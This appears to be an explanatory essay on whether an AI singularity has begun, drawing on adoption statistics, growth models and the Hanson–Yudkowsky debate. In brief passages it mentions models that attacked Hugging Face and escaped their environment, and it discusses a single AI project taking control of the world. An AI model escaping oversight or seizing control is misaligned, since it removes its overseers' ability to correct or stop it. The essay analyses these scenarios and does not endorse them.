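Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, reached most countries within a few years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a much shorter lag than the earlier ones. But only a minority of people use it. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026) reports a Microsoft estimate that 18.8 percent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used it in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8 percent in the first.

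Rates of AI use vary widely between countries. Only the United Arab Emirates, at 73.3 percent, and Singapore, at 64.3 percent, exceeded half, and Ireland came third with 49.9 percent. In South America, Colombia reached 25.9 percent and Brazil 20.2 percent, according to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, ranked 21st with 33.0 percent. ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses* quotes Microsoft as saying that "frontier capability does not automatically produce broad diffusion".

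Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Diffusion* a strong correlation between a country's share of AI users and its GDP. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* describes a gap in AI use that widens sharply where GDP per head is below $20,000. The company tracks this gap over time by comparing the Global North (wealthy industrialised countries) with the Global South (developing countries). The table takes its 2025 figures from Microsoft (2026), its early 2026 figures from a later Microsoft report (2026), and its latest figures from The Korea Times.

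| Period | Users in the North | Users in the South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft and most news reports say that the divide between North and South is widening. It is widening in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed because use has grown at nearly the same percentage rate in both groups. The South is more than a year behind the North, since its latest figure is still well below the North's for the first half of 2025.

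Part of the difference in AI use between the North and the South comes from unequal internet access. THD's *L'IA se répand très vite, mais aggrave le clivage* reports that 90.1 percent of people in the North have internet access, compared with 65.7 percent in the South. If these shares apply to people of working age, about 31 percent of those with access in the North used AI in the first quarter, compared with 23 percent in the South. The North's rate would then be about 30 percent higher than the South's among people with access, compared with nearly 80 percent higher among all people of working age.

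These figures partly support Vinge's idea of a scattered third world. If every country in the South caught up with the North's average, about 71 percent of the world's working-age people would still not be using AI, compared with 81 percent now. The gap between rich and poor countries therefore does not explain most non-use, and many non-users live in the same cities as users. But national differences are still too large to say that geography has stopped mattering.

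If a singularity changes all of humanity only when everybody uses the new technology, AI is nowhere near that point. Even the figure of 18.8 percent of the working-age population may overstate how many people AI has transformed. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) explains that a person counts as a user after using any generative AI tool during the period. A student who asked for one poem counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. We would learn more from data on depth of use, which mattered so much for earlier technologies.

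The estimates also have technical weaknesses. Microsoft starts from anonymous data on the use of its own products and adjusts them for internet access, device ownership and similar factors. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of greater uncertainty for Russia, Iran and parts of China. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* adds that Microsoft does not yet count every new AI service and expects a wider measure to raise China's rate. China is so large that a correction could noticeably change the world total, though probably not enough to make users a majority.

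Counts of users do not measure how many people AI affects. A bank that automates its lending decisions may affect millions of customers who have never opened a chatbot. The survey of 5,000 British employees that ITPro describes comes closer to measuring these wider effects. Thirty-five percent believed that AI had reduced their own job security and 57 percent that it hurt young people's job prospects, while 71 percent said it had a positive impact on their work. These are opinions, and workers may be wrong about why jobs are scarce, but they show that people judge AI partly by how it affects others, including some who may never use it.

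User counts are not a good measure of total output either. A country with very few users could still produce much more if its largest firms automated their factories, and output might barely rise in a country with tens of millions of users who mostly ask for recipes. ETN notes that the figures do not measure companies' investment in AI, which may matter more for output than the number of people who have tried a chatbot.

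## Would it count if it stayed inside one industry or a few AI laboratories?

Automated factories could double world output even if few people used the technology themselves. But AI might transform only the work of the companies that build it, while factories, bakeries, hospitals and building sites carried on at their usual pace. How fast the world economy grew would then depend on what other industries could do with the technology.

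### Why fast progress in one sector may not raise total output

The elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus used in his tests, measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is 2, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of computing leads firms to use about 2 percent more computing relative to everything else. Suppose an economy has only two equally weighted inputs, computing and everything else. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. The table shows output as computing grows and the other input stays at 1.

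| Computing rises to | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | Just under 2 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Infinity | 2 | Infinity | Infinity |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/E), where C is computing and E is everything else, and both start at 1. If C grows while E stays at 1, 0.5/C shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/0.5, so even infinite computing only doubles it. With an elasticity of 2, output is (0.5√C + 0.5√E)², and a hundredfold rise in computing raises it to 5.5², or about 30.

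Output can still grow quickly for a short time when computing is a poor substitute for other inputs. If computing and other inputs start with equal weights, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and computing doubles every year, output grows by 33 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second, 11 percent in the third and 6 percent in the fourth. Growth in the first year alone would pass Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity. But equal weights overstate computing's importance. If computing starts with a weight of 5 percent instead, an infinite amount of it adds only about 5 percent to output.

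Computing has already had decades of extremely fast progress. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, yet his tests found no acceleration in American productivity. His explanation is that "the economy does not run on bits alone". Phones can't produce food, and making nearly anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as computation.

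Nordhaus also separates what consumers buy from how firms produce. Suppose an economy makes only handicrafts, which hardly improve, and information, which improves very fast. If consumers readily switch to information as it gets cheaper, growth in total consumption approaches growth in the information sector but can't exceed it, because total growth is an average of the two sectors' growth rates. Growth without limit requires firms to substitute computing for other inputs in production.

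How much substitution is possible depends on what the machines can do. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus thinks these forecasts are inconsistent, and he seems to be right. If machines could do every job at a low cost, labour would no longer be scarce, and the main reason to expect a bottleneck would disappear.

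### Two types of singularity in one model

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked when automation could make growth explode, and distinguished two types of singularity. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, as in Nordhaus's simulation. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a particular date.

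Fully automating the production of goods can lead to Type I. If machines make everything, including more machines, output is A times K, where K is the number of machines and A is how much each produces in a year. Suppose people invest 30 percent of output and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. The number of machines then grows at a rate of 0.3A − 0.05. If A is 0.3, that is 4 percent a year. If better technology doubles A, the rate rises to 13 percent, and if A doubles again, it rises to 31 percent.

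Automating research can lead to Type II. In a simple version, the yearly increase in knowledge is A′ = cA^(1+φ), where A now stands for the level of knowledge and φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers find more. If φ is above zero, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date, as population does in Kremer's equation. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, φ is negative, and progress slows even if machines do all the research.

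Aghion, Jones and Jones found that an explosion does not always require complete automation. But when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, a single essential task that machines can't do may prevent it. As everything else gets cheaper, that task takes up a growing share of production costs, and growth eventually depends on how fast people get better at it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. His best-known example was the string quartet, which takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did when the music was new.

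In this model, new ideas raise productivity throughout the economy, so an explosion in research must also affect the rest of the economy. The explosion could stay inside laboratories if their discoveries were useful only for making better laboratories.

### More's Surge

Max More described a similar bottleneck, without equations, when he argued for a "Surge", in which a superintelligence mostly has to work at the pace of people and companies. A mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He concluded that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects on the world would be continuous.

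More supported this with the history of office computers. Businesses had used them for decades, but productivity had visibly improved only in the few years before he wrote, as companies redesigned their work around them. Axios makes the same point about current AI in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Even if an intelligence explosion happened rapidly inside the laboratories, daily life could take far longer to change, because companies must redesign how they work and employees must decide when to trust the systems.

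But More's conclusion depends on how many superintelligences there are. He thought that a few would make little difference, while millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements". A company that has trained one AI model can now run as many copies as its computers allow, so the case with millions seems more relevant, although in 1998 it was natural to imagine a single machine. More also thought physical change might take less time if advanced robotics and nanotechnology came before superintelligence.

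Altman's 2025 essay describes how the slow physical economy could become part of the feedback loop. People would build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. Those robots would then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, which could build chip factories and data centres. This is still a forecast, and nobody has yet built a supply chain that runs without people.

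### Whether one project could outgrow the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a more extreme possibility on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world combined, perhaps within weeks. Hanson agreed that AI could make the economy grow enormously faster, but expected many firms and countries to share in the growth.

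Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help its engineers make better tools, so it keeps the improvements to itself instead of selling them. It plans to emerge only when it can more or less take over the world. Hanson asked whether a sensible investor would fund it. He argued that tools have always helped people make other tools, and that such cycles of improvement usually run out quickly.

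His real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, linked documents and shared editing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use these tools to build better ones. He was right about the value of the tools, but other people developed them and most of the gains went to people outside his team.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse helps an engineer only a little in designing the next tool, and it doesn't change the engineer's brain. An AI that rewrote the part of itself that does the designing would get better at improving itself. He also thought that if improvement became fast enough, a project's slight lead could become overwhelming, because rivals a few weeks behind would have no time to catch up.

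They disagreed partly about what makes a mind capable. If a few deep insights matter most, one team might find them first. Hanson thought capability came mostly from a huge number of small pieces of knowledge, which no single team could produce faster than everyone else together. He also expected ideas to leak, and recent job moves in the industry fit this. Axios reports that Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several other researchers are leaving to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. Lilian Weng left the start-up she had co-founded and went to OpenAI to lead work on self-improving AI.

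This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky. People take their knowledge with them when they change employers, but that happens over months, so it would do little to close a gap that opened within weeks. If AI systems did most of the research, the most valuable knowledge might also be in software that the company could keep secret.

The two men argued about whether the cause of a singularity would be local. Yudkowsky expected the effects to be global because he thought one project would end up in control. A project that could transform the world but chose not to would be a different case. Some forecasters use "tech company singularity" for the point at which a company could become a world leader in almost any industry within about a year of choosing to. A company meets this definition even if its board decides not to use the ability, so no other industry has to change.

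### What people mean when they say it has begun

Altman's claims from 2025 and 2026 concern an early, gradual feedback loop. In his essay he writes that "the takeoff has started", but he describes people using AI to do AI research faster. He grants that this is not the same as a system rewriting its own code autonomously, and calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones again. He also writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

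His meaning is therefore compatible with most lives going on as before, at least for some time. However, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against a singularity in this sense. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Fortune) that each new capability could be treated as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

Elon Musk has used at least two definitions. In January 2026, according to LaPresse (2026), he called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", after which AI surpasses human intelligence and brings an age of abundance. This definition is more about what can no longer be prevented than what has already happened. In the summer he argued differently, saying that we are in the singularity because "AI is already superhuman at many things". Even a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division,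 so this standard is much lower than Good's, which required a machine to outdo people at every intellectual activity.

Demis Hassabis uses "singularity" for a period, as Kurzweil did. After his remark about the "foothills" in May, he told Semafor that he meant "the era that we're in". He gave examples of what had begun, including AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), better automated coding and faster work in science and mathematics. In June he said that artificial general intelligence might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times as fast (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). A change that large could not stay inside a few laboratories. The word "foothills" suggests that most of the change is still to come, so he is claiming less than Altman and Musk.

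Runaway improvement and loss of human control are separate conditions, but some of those who deny that the singularity has begun also require the second. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that an AI would have to escape its test environment, set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped but did not meet the other two conditions, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The Week quotes a commentator, Szczerba, who also finds no evidence of a "runaway cycle beyond human control". Good's intelligence explosion, however, could happen under perfect human control, and he hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile.

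Riemer and Peter (2026), two professors at the University of Sydney, give the most detailed denial in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. For a singularity, they require machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and to improve itself repeatedly, and they argue that current systems do neither. The numbers inside a language model are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Making a smarter model requires another training run, which people start. They also doubt that machines can surpass people in general, because there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing.

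The argument from fixed numbers is weaker than it looks, because in Good's and Chalmers's accounts each machine designs a better successor and need not change its own design. A model that cannot learn while running could still write the training program for the next one. The point about human-initiated training is stronger. Axios reports that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. Riemer and Peter also call their definition precise and credit it to Vinge's 1993 essay, although two of Vinge's four routes to superhumanity involved enhancing human intelligence.

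### How strong the feedback loop is

Axios defines the singularity as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". This is probably the easiest definition to meet. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, even without AI, so a feedback loop of some kind already exists. A singularity depends on whether that loop is strong enough to keep speeding up by itself.

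Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that researchers can try to measure. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers or the computing power for training. They use "intelligence explosion" only when AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. This is far more demanding than Chalmers's definition, which only requires machines to become far more intelligent than people.

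In their basic model, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level. The model has two feedback loops. In one, existing algorithms make it easier or harder to find better ones. In the other, which they call the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. An elasticity here is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another, not the elasticity of substitution. Progress accelerates if the two loops' strengths add up to more than one.

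Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a 1 percent rise in efficiency makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and each 1 percent rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 percent. The core loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If the other loop has a strength of 0.3, the total is 0.7, and progress slows down unless someone adds more researchers or computers. If AI then becomes twice as useful for research, the core loop's strength rises to 0.8 and the total to 1.1, so progress accelerates.

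Cunningham and colleagues then put real data into the model, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. They found that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research and development at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimated the actual gain at about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way, but they think the effect has been growing and don't rule one out in the near future.

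The 9 percent figure is the weaker of the two because it depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity. METR (2026), the AI-testing organisation where Cunningham works, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for a large acceleration of AI research *before* full automation. An outside observer who watched only for full automation could miss the start of that acceleration.

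According to The Decoder, the AI laboratory Anthropic believes it is heading toward a point where a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the AI model Claude already writes so much of Anthropic's code that people can't review it fast enough.

Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, to explain the problem. Suppose half the time on a project goes to writing code and half to reviewing it. If writing becomes eight times as fast, the project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing takes no time, the project becomes only twice as fast. The arithmetic is the same as in the 0.5 column of the table above, so the same kind of bottleneck can hold back a single laboratory as well as a whole economy.

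A laboratory could also hand most of its research to AI without making discoveries any faster, just as a factory can replace most of its workers with machines and still make the same number of cars. AI's share of the work is therefore a poor measure of how strong the loop is.

Cunningham and colleagues list possible bottlenecks besides human judgment, including data and the computing power needed for experiments. Like More's superintelligence, AI researchers have to wait for experiments. A faster thinker can choose better experiments but can't make the chips run faster, and testing a new training method may take a large number of chips for days.

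### If the loop never leaves the laboratory

World output has been growing by about 3 percent a year, according to the International Monetary Fund, and at that rate it doubles in about 23 years. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, while world output rose by roughly a fifth. One industry can therefore progress far faster than the world economy, although the 700-fold gain was not a self-sustaining acceleration, because companies were also adding researchers and computers.

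The gap could become much wider. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. An AI might become very good at improving AI without getting much better at running a hospital, in which case the feedback loop would be strong but patients and economists would notice almost nothing.

An AI that excels only at AI research is harder to classify than Nielsen's superintelligence in its niche, because it isn't a superintelligence in the usual sense. It also wouldn't be Good's ultraintelligent machine, since it would fail at some intellectual activities. The acceleration in AI research would be self-sustaining as Cunningham and colleagues define it, but it would meet Chalmers's definition only if the gains spread to intelligence in general. It would not meet Hanson's or Hall's definition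 while world economic growth stayed at 3 percent.

Even so, the loop would leave some trace in economic statistics. Companies need data centres, power stations and chips, and statisticians count spending on new equipment as part of output, so the loop would look like an investment boom. Cunningham and colleagues include this spending in one of their models, where higher output pays for more computing power. If growth rose only because investors were paying for laboratories, and fell back when they stopped, the discoveries would have added little. The railway booms of the nineteenth century also raised spending while the track was being laid, but the railways then carried freight for the rest of the economy.

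The case is harder still to judge early on, when nobody could tell from world output whether the loop was going to spread or stop. Suppose a laboratory's useful output starts at a millionth of the world total, or somewhat over $100 million a year, and doubles every month. After ten months it is about a thousandth of the total, still too small to distinguish from ordinary errors in the figures. Ten months later it equals the rest of the world economy. More's obstacles might hold the loop back at any point, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that an acceleration can sustain itself for a while and then run into a bottleneck.

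If the loop did stop, the events inside the laboratory during those ten months would be the same whether or not it later spread, so it would be odd to call them a singularity only if it did. People who define the singularity by growth can reply that many things become important only because of what follows. A few families planting cereals were not an agricultural revolution, and would not have become one if their neighbours and descendants had gone back to foraging. Both views are reasonable. The growth definition is more useful to a forecaster who cares about jobs or incomes, but someone responsible for the laboratory's safety needs a definition that covers what happens inside it.

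Someone would also have to know that the loop existed. On one public test, which asks AI systems to reproduce the results of published research from its code and data, the success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent fifteen months later. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, which requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Without such figures, people outside the companies could have only the companies' word that the loop existed.
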